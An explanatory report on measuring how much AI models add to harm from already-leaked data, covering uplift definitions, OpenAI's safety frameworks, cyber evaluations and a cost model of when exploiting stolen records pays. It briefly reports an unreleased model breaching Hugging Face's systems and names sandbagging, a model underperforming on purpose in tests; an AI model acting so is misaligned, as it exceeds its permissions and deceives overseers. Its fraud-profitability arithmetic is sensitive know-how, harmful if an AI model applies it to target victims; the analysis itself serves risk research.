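# Measuring how much AI adds to the harm from data that has already leaked

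## Leaked data and the meaning of uplift

Leaked data is information about people or organisations that its holder no longer controls. A thief may copy it from a company's systems, or the company may leave a storage server open to anyone who finds the address. Copies then spread, and nobody can retrieve them. The leaked-data stockpile is all the stolen or exposed data now in circulation, whether or not anyone has exploited it, and it runs to billions of records.

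Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read, sort and compare this material. A competent investigator or fraudster could already do nearly everything with a stolen record that a model can. Most of the people in the stockpile have been protected because the work takes hours and usually pays badly. This makes AI's contribution awkward to measure, because a model may increase the harm without doing anything new.

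Suppose a sexual-health clinic leaks an appointment list with 4,000 rows, one per patient, each giving a mobile number, a date and a clinician's initials. The list contains no names or diagnoses. A stranger who opens it learns that someone with a certain phone number had an appointment on a certain date, which does most patients no harm. But two other leaks are in circulation. One, from a clothes shop, pairs mobile numbers with names and home addresses. The other is the email archive of a large local employer. Someone who joins all three can work out that a particular accountant, at a particular address, was at the clinic on the morning she told her manager she was at the dentist.

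### What the stockpile contains

The shop's file is an account database, the most orderly kind of leak, with one row per customer and the same columns in every row. In October 2024 a seller using the name Satanic offered 350 million records from the American retailers Hot Topic, Box Lunch and Torrid. The data included names, addresses, emails, phone numbers, birth dates and payment details, according to a security researcher quoted in Communications of the ACM's *The Infamous Infostealer*. Ordinary software can sort such a table in seconds and easily join it to another that shares a column, such as phone numbers. But the rows show things like a customer's address and taste in clothes, and very little that the customer would pay to keep secret.

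Identity records hold the details that institutions use to establish who someone is, such as national identity numbers, birth dates, passport scans and driving licences. They are useful mainly for impersonating that person. They also stay useful for longer than passwords, which are quick to change, because details such as a date of birth are permanent. A breach corpus is a collection of account databases or identity records leaked from one or more breached organisations.

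An infostealer log contains data from one person's device. Infostealers are malware that copies useful data from a computer and sends it to the operator. According to the Australian government's guidance page *Information stealer malware*, this data can include saved logins, session cookies (small files that keep a browser signed in), browsing and search history, stored card details, chat logs, documents and screenshots of the desktop. *Tracking What Works* (Ruellan, 2026), a study from the monitoring company Flare Systems, counted more than 110 million such logs circulating on underground platforms over five years.

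A log is half structured, with a list of passwords alongside whatever else happened to be on the machine. It is particularly dangerous because it links accounts that the owner kept separate, which would let someone searching logs identify a whistleblower. Recorded Future's *Caught in the Net* (2024) describes a good use of the same method. The firm's analysts searched logs for logins to known sources of child sexual abuse material, found about 3,300 users, and passed the data to the police.

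Email archives and document dumps are the least structured leaks and often the most revealing. An email at least has a sender, a recipient and a date, while a document dump is a mix of contracts, scans, spreadsheets and transcripts in whatever folders their owner used. In October 2026, *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, 2026) described an exposure at the AI service 302.ai that included private chats and business documents. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the files came to more than 22 terabytes and included over 144,000 chat logs containing personal information, but investigators did not confirm any malicious access. The incident is therefore good evidence of what a dump contains, but it doesn't show that anyone hostile has a copy.

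### Why cost has worked as protection

Turning any of this into money or leverage takes several kinds of labour. Someone has to clean the files, which arrive with broken characters, duplicates and the same phone number in three formats. Someone has to do record linkage, which means working out which records in different datasets describe the same person. This is difficult because people move house, change their names when they marry, and share phones with relatives. Someone also has to read the material, and the employer's archive in the clinic example might hold two million messages, of which four matter. Finally, someone has to choose victims, since most of the 4,000 patients have little money or would ignore a threat.

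Ruellan calls manual analysis of infostealer logs unrealistic at their present volume. The remark is about researchers and defenders, but thieves have the same limits on their time. The analysis no longer has to be manual, however. Ruellan and colleagues had already used GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model, to read the screenshots in logs and identify how each infection happened, and the 2026 study applied that pipeline to 53,896 logs from about two months of 2025.

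Latent harm is harm that a stockpile of leaked data could do but has not done, because exploiting the data has cost more than it yields. The claim that most of the stockpile fits this description is inferred from the cost of the work, not established by counting unused records. Some data goes unused for other reasons, such as cancelled cards and changed passwords, and making it cheaper to read will not make it usable.

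Lawyers use the term "practical obscurity" for the protection that information has when it is hard to find. The best-known statement of the idea is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A television reporter and a press group had asked the FBI for Charles Medico's criminal-history sheet. They argued that he had almost no privacy left to lose, because the events on any such sheet were already public. The Court disagreed, seeing "a vast difference" between records that a diligent search of courthouses and police stations might turn up and one computerised summary of them all. On this view, a compilation can damage privacy more than its separate pieces do. The clinic's patients are in Medico's position, except that the information about them is scattered across leaks instead of public records.

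Hartzog and Stutzman applied the idea to the internet in *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013). They consider information obscure when unintended recipients are unlikely to discover or understand it. Being hard to discover and being hard to understand are separate protections, and a leak can remove one while leaving the other. Anyone who downloads the clinic's list has discovered it but still doesn't understand it without the other two files.

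Language models mostly affect the work of understanding leaked data. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) use "practical obscurity" for the assumption that deanonymisation (finding the real identity behind a pseudonymous or redacted record) is possible in theory but too expensive to do broadly. Older automatic methods needed structured data, such as tables of film ratings. Less structured data required skilled investigators, who spent their time on high-value targets. Lermen and colleagues gave the job to an AI agent, a model that searches the web on its own, and it did in minutes what could take a person hours, at $1 to $4 per profile. They worked on forum profiles and interview transcripts, not stolen files, so the price is only a hint about the clinic's case.

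### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

Uplift is the difference between what an actor achieves with an AI model and without it, other things equal. The field has not agreed on this definition. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists competing uses: a paper from the research institute RAND applies the word to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI safety institute links it to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for improvement from one model version to the next.

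For harm, the most usable version comes from Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*. They define harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow, and they express it as a ratio:

*U* = performance with the model ÷ performance without the model

A value of 1 means that the model made no difference. If the user could not do the task without help, the denominator is zero and *U* is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a "novel-capability flag" that deserves the closest scrutiny.

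That ratio depends heavily on its denominator, which is set by the baseline, meaning the tools, data and skills that the actor is assumed to have without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues give their unassisted participants web search and other common resources, because a comparison with people who had no resources would overstate what the model adds. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses cyberattackers who make little or no use of AI as its baseline.

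Marginal risk applies the same comparison to society's risk rather than one user's performance. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) introduced it into the debate over open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. They asked how much these models raise the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technology, such as web search, already allow. The answer can reverse depending on what a model is compared with. If thieves already have a free model that reads stolen email well enough, one more model adds almost no risk, even though AI as a whole may have added a great deal. The risk added by that one model matters to a developer deciding whether to release it, but a bank planning for next year's fraud needs to account for AI as a whole.

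A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something that could cause serious harm. Murray and colleagues describe the usual practice as if-then rules, in which a score above a threshold triggers certain safeguards. Some of these evaluations include human participants. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) tabulates such studies for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In one of them, models made 57 novices about four times as accurate on biology tasks.

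### Three ways a model can add harm

A model can make possible something no one could do before. It can let less skilled people do what only experts could. Or it can reduce the work in a task that many people already know how to do, so that they can do it in bulk.

Brundage and colleagues (2018) had already drawn this distinction in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which separated new threats from the expansion of existing ones. They expected cheaper attacks to bring in more attackers, a faster rate of attack and a wider set of targets. Murray and colleagues make part of this measurable by estimating yearly damage from the number of attackers, the attempts each makes, the chance of success and the damage per success. They call a rise in the quantity of attacks "volume uplift". Across their nine attack scenarios, no single factor accounted for most of the added risk, and the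 quantity of attacks mattered as well as their quality. The estimates rest on the judgement of experts and of language models standing in for experts, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

Leaked data belongs mainly under cheap bulk work, though the line between that and new capability is blurry, and Lermen and colleagues describe it both ways. They write that models threaten pseudonymity by cutting cost, not necessarily by exceeding human capability, since a skilled investigator would notice the same clues. But their conclusion says that many of the attacks would not have been possible before, because structured data was lacking. Both can be true, since a person could always identify one forum user from her posts, but nobody could do it for ten thousand users. Whether the capability is new therefore depends on how many people the task is to identify.

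The clinic example shows how much that choice matters. (All the figures are illustrative.) A skilled thief who values her time at $30 an hour needs two hours to trace one patient through the three leaks, so each patient costs her $60. She expects to make an average of $5 from an ordinary patient, because nearly everyone ignores the threat. She drops the idea, or at most looks for a few local people she has already heard of. With a model, each patient takes two minutes of her time, worth $1, and $1 in fees, the bottom of the range that Lermen and colleagues reported. Each patient now costs her $2, less than the $5 she expects to make, so working through the whole list is profitable.

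The value of *U* here depends on what the test measures. If it measures whether she can identify a given patient, *U* is 1 and the model looks harmless, because she could already do that before. If it counts the patients she traces in a forty-hour week, the total rises from 20 to 1,200 and *U* is 60. The ratio works equally well for either measure, so somebody has to decide which one to use.

Tracing a patient is only part of the thief's job, so the figure of 60 is not enough to justify alarm. She also has to make contact, collect payment and avoid arrest. If all that costs $10 a patient, her total falls from $70 to $12, which is still more than $5, so the list still goes unused. Cheap reading releases latent harm only where the cost of reading was a large enough part of the total that cutting it makes the crime profitable.

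Testing only what a model can do may overlook how it changes what is worth an attacker's time. Murray and colleagues call capability assessment an imperfect proxy for risk, partly because it leaves out how attackers behave. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how a developer can account for effort by estimating how much time a harmful act takes with and without an AI assistant, and how much time novices would be willing to spend on it. That second estimate probably matters more for fraud than for weapons. Someone bent on mass murder may put up with months of extra work, but people who live off stolen data need the work to be profitable, so a change in the time it takes can determine whether they target the clinic's patients at all.

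## What current capability evaluations test and leave out

AI developers test for the kind of harm the clinic's thief does only if they have decided it is worth testing for. They set out those decisions in safety frameworks, which list the dangers they test for and the precautions they will take when a model reaches a given level. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published two frameworks that bear on leaked data, and it describes many of its tests in detail when it releases a model. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own frameworks, so a gap in OpenAI's testing doesn't prove there is one in theirs.

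### OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas, which the company calls Tracked Categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. Each has a High threshold and a Critical one. A model that reaches High must have strong safeguards before release, and a model that reaches Critical must have them while OpenAI is still developing it. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

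- Plausible: someone can trace a causal path from frontier AI to a severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could reach thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, existing tools could not produce the outcome "at that scale, by that threat actor, or for that cost".
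- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible measure can put it right.

Measurability is not a major obstacle for leaked data, since Lermen and colleagues have already estimated what it costs to identify people from their writing. Plausibility depends on severity, because the causal path has to end in a severe harm.

The net-new criterion can cover the thief, even though misusing stolen records is an old crime, because it mentions scale, actor and cost. A competent thief could have identified one clinic patient years ago, but not 1,200 in a week at $2 each, the figures used in the illustration. An assessor could treat the outcome as identifying one patient or as identifying 1,200 at that speed and price, but the criterion's wording favours the second.

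OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the post announcing the new version, describes High capability as the kind that could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical capability as the kind that opens unprecedented ones. A model that only increases an existing type of crime can therefore reach High if the increase is large enough. For cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, and the danger OpenAI names is a greater volume of existing attacks. Reading two million stolen emails is certainly a bottleneck, but it is less clear whether it is part of a "cyber operation", because OpenAI's two examples are automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets and automating the discovery and use of software flaws.

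The severity criterion is much harder to meet. If, for illustration, each victim of AI-assisted fraud loses $500, it would take 400 million victims, more than the population of the United States, to reach $200 billion, the minimum for "hundreds of billions". OpenAI's definition has no time limit and does not require a single event, so an assessor could add up many years of small frauds. But she would have to decide whether to count frauds committed with one model, with all of OpenAI's models, or with AI of any kind. The losses from any one model are likely to be far below the threshold.

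This scale leaves out some of the harms the patients could suffer. An accountant whose employer learns about her appointment, for example, is not killed or gravely injured, and she may not lose any money.

The timing criterion covers harm that is instantaneous or irremediable. Fraud losses don't meet it, because they build up over months and banks can undo many of them by refunding customers and cancelling cards. Exposure meets it because nobody can make an employer forget what was exposed, but exposure is also the part of the harm that is hardest to express in deaths or dollars.

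### The 2021 baseline

The net-new criterion needs a baseline, and OpenAI gives the example of tools and resources "available as of 2021", the year before ChatGPT came out. The High threshold for biology uses the same year. A model reaches it if it gives novices meaningful help beyond what they could get from unlimited access to 2021 tools.

Comparing models with a fixed year suits a harm that grows as the work gets cheaper. Suppose, again for illustration, that five successive models each cut the cost of tracing a patient by 40 per cent. The thief's cost falls from $60 to $36, then to $21.60, $12.96, $7.78 and finally $4.67. Only the fifth model brings it below the $5 she expects to make. A tester who compares each model with its predecessor finds the same 40 per cent cut every time and has no reason to single out the fifth, whereas a comparison with 2021 shows that the cost has fallen by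 92 per cent and the crime is now profitable.

The date makes it unclear, though, how to classify a thief who uses a small model from 2024, which is neither a 2021 tool nor frontier AI. The case is realistic, since Ruellan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to read the screenshots in infostealer logs. If an old, cheap model is good enough, the outcome is new since 2021, but restricting the latest model will do little to prevent it.

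OpenAI addresses part of this problem under the heading of marginal risk. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, as long as doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. OpenAI uses the 2021 baseline to help decide what to track, but models already on the market can also affect how strictly it safeguards its own.

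Leaked data complicates the test in a way that biology doesn't, because the stockpile of data has also grown since 2021. The Hot Topic records, for example, went on sale in October 2024. A thief limited to what was available in 2021 would lack those records as well as the model, so the comparison would attribute to the model harm that partly came from the new leak. To isolate what the model adds, a tester has to give both sides the same data and vary only the tools.

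### A lower bar, but for a single incident

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements. It serves as the company's framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and as its public summary under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It does not replace the earlier document, which OpenAI (2026) called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

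The governance framework covers foreseeable and material risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, "arising from a single incident". This dollar threshold is at most 1/200 of the earlier figure. For diffuse harm, however, the single-incident requirement may matter more than the dollar threshold.

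The definition doesn't specify whether the incident is the original breach or one criminal's campaign. If it is the breach, the $1 billion threshold is plausible, since it would take losses of less than $3 on each of the 350 million records in the Hot Topic sale. If it is the campaign, the thief would have to take $250,000 from each of the clinic's 4,000 patients. The definition also introduces its figures with the word "including", so a determined assessor could argue for counting a harm that meets neither.

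The choice of categories probably matters more in practice than the definition. The four categories are cyber offence, weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Cyber offence comes closest to covering the thief, because it includes "attack scaling" and lower barriers to entry, and its middle tier covers models that remove bottlenecks for small organisations. Extortion and theft are named under loss of control, but they refer there to things a model does autonomously, which excludes a person who uses a model to plan her own extortion.

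OpenAI is also revising the older framework. In August 2026, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to make changes that would bring its safeguards together across training and deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the rewriting as already under way. OpenAI cited its models' growing hacking ability and an incident in which one of them, then unreleased, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Neither reason has much to do with small losses spread over many people. OpenAI was still using the three tracked areas that November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity and High for the other two, according to findings quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026).

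### What the cyber tests cover

A framework's wording can allow for a harm that nobody tests for, so the tests are better evidence. OpenAI reports its tests in system cards, which it publishes alongside new models. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is useful to examine because Astra was the first model OpenAI designated Critical for cybersecurity, after its predecessors had reached only High, as the company announced in *Path to Astra* (2026).

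An attacker usually starts by finding a flaw in an organisation's software and using it to break in. She then moves through the network until she reaches something valuable. Cleaning, linking and reading the stolen data come after that. The table sorts Astra's cyber tests by these stages. It includes three sets of tests by the security company Irregular and one by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), described in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

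| Test | What the model starts with | What it has to do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 41 known flaws in a browser component, with source code and fixes | Turn each flaw into control of the program | Breaking in |
| ExploitBench, internal version | Flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff | The same | Breaking in |
| SEC-bench Pro | Two browser components with 183 confirmed flaws | Produce something that sets off a flaw | Finding flaws |
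| ExploitGym | 869 challenges, each with a known flaw and a demonstration of it | Run unauthorised code on a remote target | Breaking in |
| SRE-Bench | 262 compiled programs without source code | Work out how they function | Groundwork for finding flaws |
| Sandbox Bench | 22 challenges with source code | Recover a protected token | Finding flaws, breaking in |
| Expert-supervised tests | A browser and the core of an operating system | Find and exploit unknown flaws | Finding flaws, breaking in |
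| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Real software and hardware | Achieve a set security objective | Finding flaws, breaking in |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Long offensive tasks | Complete an attack of many steps | Probably several |
| Atomic Challenges (Irregular) | 22 short challenges | Exploit flaws, simulate network attacks, evade detection | Finding flaws, breaking in, network attack |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | A company network with no planted way in | Find a route through it and exploit it | All stages up to access |

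None of these tests, as their makers describe them, starts with already stolen data. They are still difficult. In the expert-supervised tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack in 29 hours. Experts then noticed that the browser build lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that, with its safeguards off, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on AISI's network.

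Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* explains that FrontierCyber uses real systems without planted flaws. Astra solved 86 of its 226 challenges, and one flaw it found would let a stranger read and change any data in a widely used cloud database. The task is complete once the model has access to the database, so the result doesn't measure how much Astra would help a thief with the clinic's list, which someone else has already obtained.

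The tests have also moved further from her kind of work as models have improved. OpenAI retired the two tests it had used for its High threshold, which concerns volume and bottlenecks, because models were scoring close to the maximum. It now mainly tests whether a model can attack well-defended systems without human guidance. This focus makes sense if the aim is to find the most dangerous new ability, but a model could get much better at sorting stolen email without any change in these scores.

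Another limitation is that most of the cyber results lack a baseline without AI. Testers record how many flaws Astra exploits and compare it with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but they don't report how many the same attacker would exploit without either model. The biology tests are closer to what a study of leaked data would need. On a set of 322 questions about problems in virology experiments, OpenAI compares the model with human specialists and treats about 31 per cent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, as a warning level. Astra scored 56 per cent. This still compares a model with a person, whereas measuring uplift requires comparing a person who has a model with a person who doesn't. OpenAI also draws on laboratory studies that measure uplift more directly.

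OpenAI also scored one set of its biology questions with refusals counted as correct answers, which raised Astra's score from 63 to 90 per cent. This is a useful precaution, because anyone who tests a model on personal records could also get many refusals and might mistake them for a lack of ability.

The cyber results include cost estimates, but only as a supplement. Irregular estimated that each successful solution cost about a third as much with Astra as with GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming equal prices per token (the small unit of text by which developers charge). On SRE-Bench, Astra solved more of the challenges than its predecessor with about a quarter of the output. Testers can evidently collect such figures, but they have no threshold that depends on them.

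The card's safety overview includes fraud among several kinds of harmful request that Astra handles more safely than its predecessor when acting as an agent. This is useful evidence about whether the model will help with fraud, but it doesn't show how much a fraudster would gain if it did. Whether a model will help is also hard to test with leaked data, because much of the work looks innocent. Matching two customer lists by phone number is an ordinary office task, and nothing in the prompt or files may show that one of the lists is stolen.

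The tests behind the best-known cyber ratings do not measure the use of stolen data, so neither a Critical rating nor a low one shows whether a model makes leaked records more dangerous. OpenAI or AISI may have run tests on fraud, privacy or profiling that these documents do not cover, and may have kept the results private.

### Whether diffuse harm belongs in a safety framework

OpenAI could reply that the omission is deliberate. It writes in the framework that it set a high bar so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work covers many lesser harms. The high bar makes practical sense because the strictest measures are expensive, and a developer that applied them to every crime would soon find reasons to weaken them.

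After concluding that Astra might be Critical, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet its stricter security rules, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It also extended its monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. OpenAI estimated that its monitoring system uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the models it monitors. Precautions on that scale make sense for a model that can break into hardened systems unaided, but they would be hard to justify for one whose main fault is that it matches customer records cheaply.

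OpenAI has already excluded one kind of diffuse harm on these grounds. The first version of its framework tracked persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do. The 2025 version dropped it because the risks did not fit the definition of severe harm. OpenAI said it would continue to study how persuasive its models are, restrict the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigate misuse. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found the argument unconvincing. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society as a whole, but said OpenAI still had to do its part. He also pointed out that the harm could be serious, since the old Critical threshold described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their own interest.

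What happened to the restrictions can also happen to testing. In its 2026 governance framework, OpenAI includes harmful manipulation but describes its approach as exploratory, and suggests that monitoring models after release may work better than evaluating them beforehand. That may be right for influence operations, which depend on how people use a model over time. It is less convincing for leaked data, because a tester can give a model a lawful set of records and count the correct matches before release.

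The other part of the reply, that usage policies, monitoring and the criminal law already deal with fraud, is partly true. OpenAI lists credential theft, malware and the exploitation of other people's systems among the activities its safeguards block. Most of the examples concern getting into systems, though the list is not exhaustive. Monitoring can catch customers who misuse OpenAI's own service, some of whom appear in company threat reports, but it cannot detect a thief who runs an open model on her own computer.

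Everything the thief does was already illegal when it cost her $60 a patient, but the poor return stopped her. If one person can now trace sixty times as many people in a week and the police have no more investigators, each of her crimes may well be less likely to lead to an arrest.

These replies give good reasons not to treat leaked-data fraud like a biological weapon, but much weaker reasons not to measure it. A developer can measure a harm without promising to halt development over it, and the people who write usage policies, run monitoring systems or set a bank's fraud budget also need to know how much a model adds to the harm.

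OpenAI's framework has a suitable place for such work in its Research Categories, which cover capabilities that don't meet the five criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. They include nuclear and radiological threats and a model's ability to underperform on purpose in tests. For these, OpenAI commits to developing threat models, improving measurement and publishing summaries where feasible. But a Research Category must still have some connection to severe harm. To show that leaked data has such a connection, researchers would first have to estimate how large the losses could become, and that estimate depends on the kind of measurement the category is meant to support.

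## Writing the threat model: which records are worth exploiting

Estimating those losses starts with a threat model, which describes who might attack, what they want, what they already have and how they could use it to cause harm. For leaked data, much of that description is about money. The clinic's thief already has the files and the skill, so the threat model mainly has to show which of the 4,000 patients' records are worth her time to exploit, and how many more would be once she can use AI.

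### The path from record to loss

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an attack as a chain of stages that ends, like the cyber tests, with an objective such as stealing data, which is roughly where the clinic's thief begins. The Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley (2014) goes further in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, where a criminal who wants money has to choose a target, gain access to something and turn that access into cash. For stolen records, a tester could divide this work into six stages: obtain, parse, link, rank, approach or apply, and cash out. Parsing, linking and ranking mean cleaning files, matching records and choosing victims. The thief then contacts the victim, or applies for something in the victim's name, and turns the result into money that nobody can take back.

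Each stage has a cost and a success rate. The thief pays nothing for later stages once a record drops out, so the expected cost of starting on a record is the first stage's cost, plus the second stage's cost multiplied by the chance of reaching it, and so on. The table follows 1,000 of the clinic's patients. Its figures are invented, but the costs of parsing, linking and ranking still add up to the $60 and $2 that the thief spends on tracing one patient.

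| Stage | Patients entering | Share who get through | Cost each without AI | Cost each with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain | 1,000 | 100% | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| Parse | 1,000 | 90% | $5 | $0.20 |
| Link | 900 | 50% | $35 | $1.20 |
| Rank | 450 | 10% | $20 | $0.60 |
| Approach | 45 | 20% | $20 | $20 |
| Cash out | 9 | 1 in 3 | $100 | $100 |

Three patients pay. If the thief still collects an average of $5 for every patient she starts with, the three pay her $5,000 in total. The work costs $47,400 without AI, so she would lose $42,400 and has no reason to start. With AI it costs $3,450, and she makes a profit of $1,550.

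In the table, parsing, linking and ranking make up 96 per cent of the cost without AI. With AI, more than half the cost is in approaching victims and cashing out, so even a free model could only bring the total down to $1,900. Raising the share of patients she can link from 50 to 75 per cent would increase her profit about as much as making the model free, so a tester would need to track that share as well as the price of AI.

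*A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) uses the term "bottleneck" for a stage where the attacker faces significant hurdles. Its researchers looked for them by analysing incident data and asking experts to estimate the relative cost of each phase in historical attacks. Fraud investigators could make similar estimates for leaked data, which would be much better than inventing the figures.

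Some parts of the chain have reported prices. *AI Agents Used to Steal 600K+ Credit-Card Records* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a single operator whose AI agents compromised 27 organisations. The Jerusalem Post's *Hackers use Chinese AI models to steal over half million credit cards* puts the cost of what appears to be the same operation at $12,000 to $18,000, or two to three cents a card, so obtaining the data was evidently not the hard part.

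Writing to victims is cheap too. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) reports using public social-media data to generate tailored scam emails for $0.002 to $0.004 each. The $20 in the table therefore has to cover everything after the first message, such as answering questions and keeping up the pressure. AI may well do some of that work, which would make $20 too high.

### Why careful attacks stayed rare

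Before language models, criminals could attack many people only by putting little effort into each one. Herley (2010), in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, explains why this limit protected most internet users. He distinguishes scalable attacks, whose cost grows more slowly than the number of people attacked, from attacks that take work on each victim. Spam is scalable because sending ten million emails costs little more than sending five million.

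One documented spam campaign sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. Suppose it only broke even, so it also cost $2,800. For the same money, an attacker who puts an hour of minimum-wage work into each target can reach 386 people, and has to make about 900,000 times as much from each of them to match the spammer's income. In an experiment Herley cites, adding personal details to phishing emails raised their success rate from 16 to 72 per cent, a 4.5-fold increase that is far too small to close that gap.

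The careful attacker therefore has to find people worth far more than average, which is possible only if value is concentrated in a few people and she can tell who they are. She leaves everyone else alone, even if their security is poor. "Non-scalable attacks have to be selective attacks," Herley said in a talk reported in Threatpost's *The Economics of Targeted Attacks* (2010).

Judging by Herley's figures, AI has not removed this limit. Each email in the campaign earned $0.000008. If tailoring made an email 4.5 times as productive, it would add about $0.00003, but the AI-written emails cost roughly a hundred times that each. At those returns, they are too expensive to send to everybody, even at less than a cent each. Sending one is profitable only if the sender has reason to expect more from the recipient, and a leaked record can provide that reason.

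Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that language models will let criminals attack both widely and carefully. They tested parts of this on real material, including half a million emails from the failed energy company Enron. Their argument rests on what they call a toy economic model, adapted from earlier work on ransomware:

*value = (profit per exploit × number affected) − cost of finding a flaw and building the exploit*

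An attacker can raise the value of an attack by making more from each victim, reaching more victims or spending less on preparation. Preparation used to be expensive, so attackers needed many victims to cover it, and tailoring the attack to each of them would have cost too much.

The formula needs adjusting for leaked data. Its cost term is an up-front cost, and whoever carried out the breach has already paid most of it. The remaining cost is the labour on each record. Carlini and colleagues include this in "profit per exploit", since cheaper ways of making money from a victim raise the profit. Working out which records a thief will use requires a separate term for this labour cost.

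In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues thought each attack they demonstrated was probably still too expensive to be profitable. They expected that to change soon, because the price of a given level of performance had fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold in three years. Three months later, *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) described a prototype that ran a whole extortion attack for about $0.70 in model fees, not including the cost of collecting the ransom. It concluded that automation would make smaller victims, once unprofitable, worth attacking.

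### The threshold rule

Suppose a thief holds *N* records. Working on any one of them costs *c*, and she expects a gain of *g*, which differs from record to record and already allows for the chance of failure. If she also has a set-up cost *F*, her profit is:

*profit = sum of (g − c) over the records she works on − F*

A record adds to this sum only if *g* is greater than *c*, so she works on those records and leaves the rest. That is the threshold rule. When the cost falls from *c₀* to *c₁*, every record with a gain between *c₁* and *c₀* becomes worth exploiting, and the added harm is the total of those gains. (This counts the thief's gain as the victim's loss, which leaves out the victim's time and distress.)

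The added harm depends on how many records have a value between the two costs. In an example with a million records, the mean gain is $2 and the cost of working on each record falls from $20 to $2. If the gains follow an exponential distribution, only about one record in 22,000 is worth more than $20. A Pareto distribution with a shape parameter of 1.5 and the same mean has a much longer tail, and about one record in 164 is worth more than $20.

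With mean gain *m*, total losses at cost *c* are:

*Exponential: L(c) = N × (c + m) × e^(−c/m)*

*Pareto: L(c) = N × m × (k/c)^(a − 1)*

Here *a* is the shape and *k* is the smallest gain, $0.67 in this case. The Pareto formula applies when *c* is at least *k*.

| | Exponential gains | Pareto gains |
|---|---|---|
| Records exploited at $20 | 45 | 6,100 |
| Records exploited at $2 | 368,000 | 192,000 |
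| Losses at $20 | $1,000 | $365,000 |
| Losses at $2 | $1.47 million | $1.15 million |
| Losses multiply by | 1,470 | 3.2 |
| Losses rise by | $1.47 million | $790,000 |

With the same model and data, the same fall in cost multiplies the harm by 1,470 under the exponential distribution and by 3.2 under the Pareto. Most of that difference comes from how much harm there was before AI. Thieves were already making good money from the best records under the Pareto distribution, while under the exponential there was hardly any crime.

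The increase in dollars varies much less than the multiple, differing by less than a factor of two between the two cases. A tester should report both. The multiple can become infinite. With exponential gains and a cost of $20, the thief makes a profit of only $91 from the whole million records, so a set-up cost of $100 would stop her altogether, leaving a baseline profit of zero.

Researchers would have to estimate which distribution is closer to the truth. The obvious evidence is police files and insurance claims, but these mostly cover records that were worth exploiting at the old cost. They contain little about the records worth between $2 and $20, which are the ones that matter. A sample of past cases could still help to tell the two distributions apart, because the average gain from an exploited record at the old cost is $22 in the exponential case and $60 in the Pareto case. However,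 the Pareto distribution here has infinite variance, so a few huge cases could distort the sample average.

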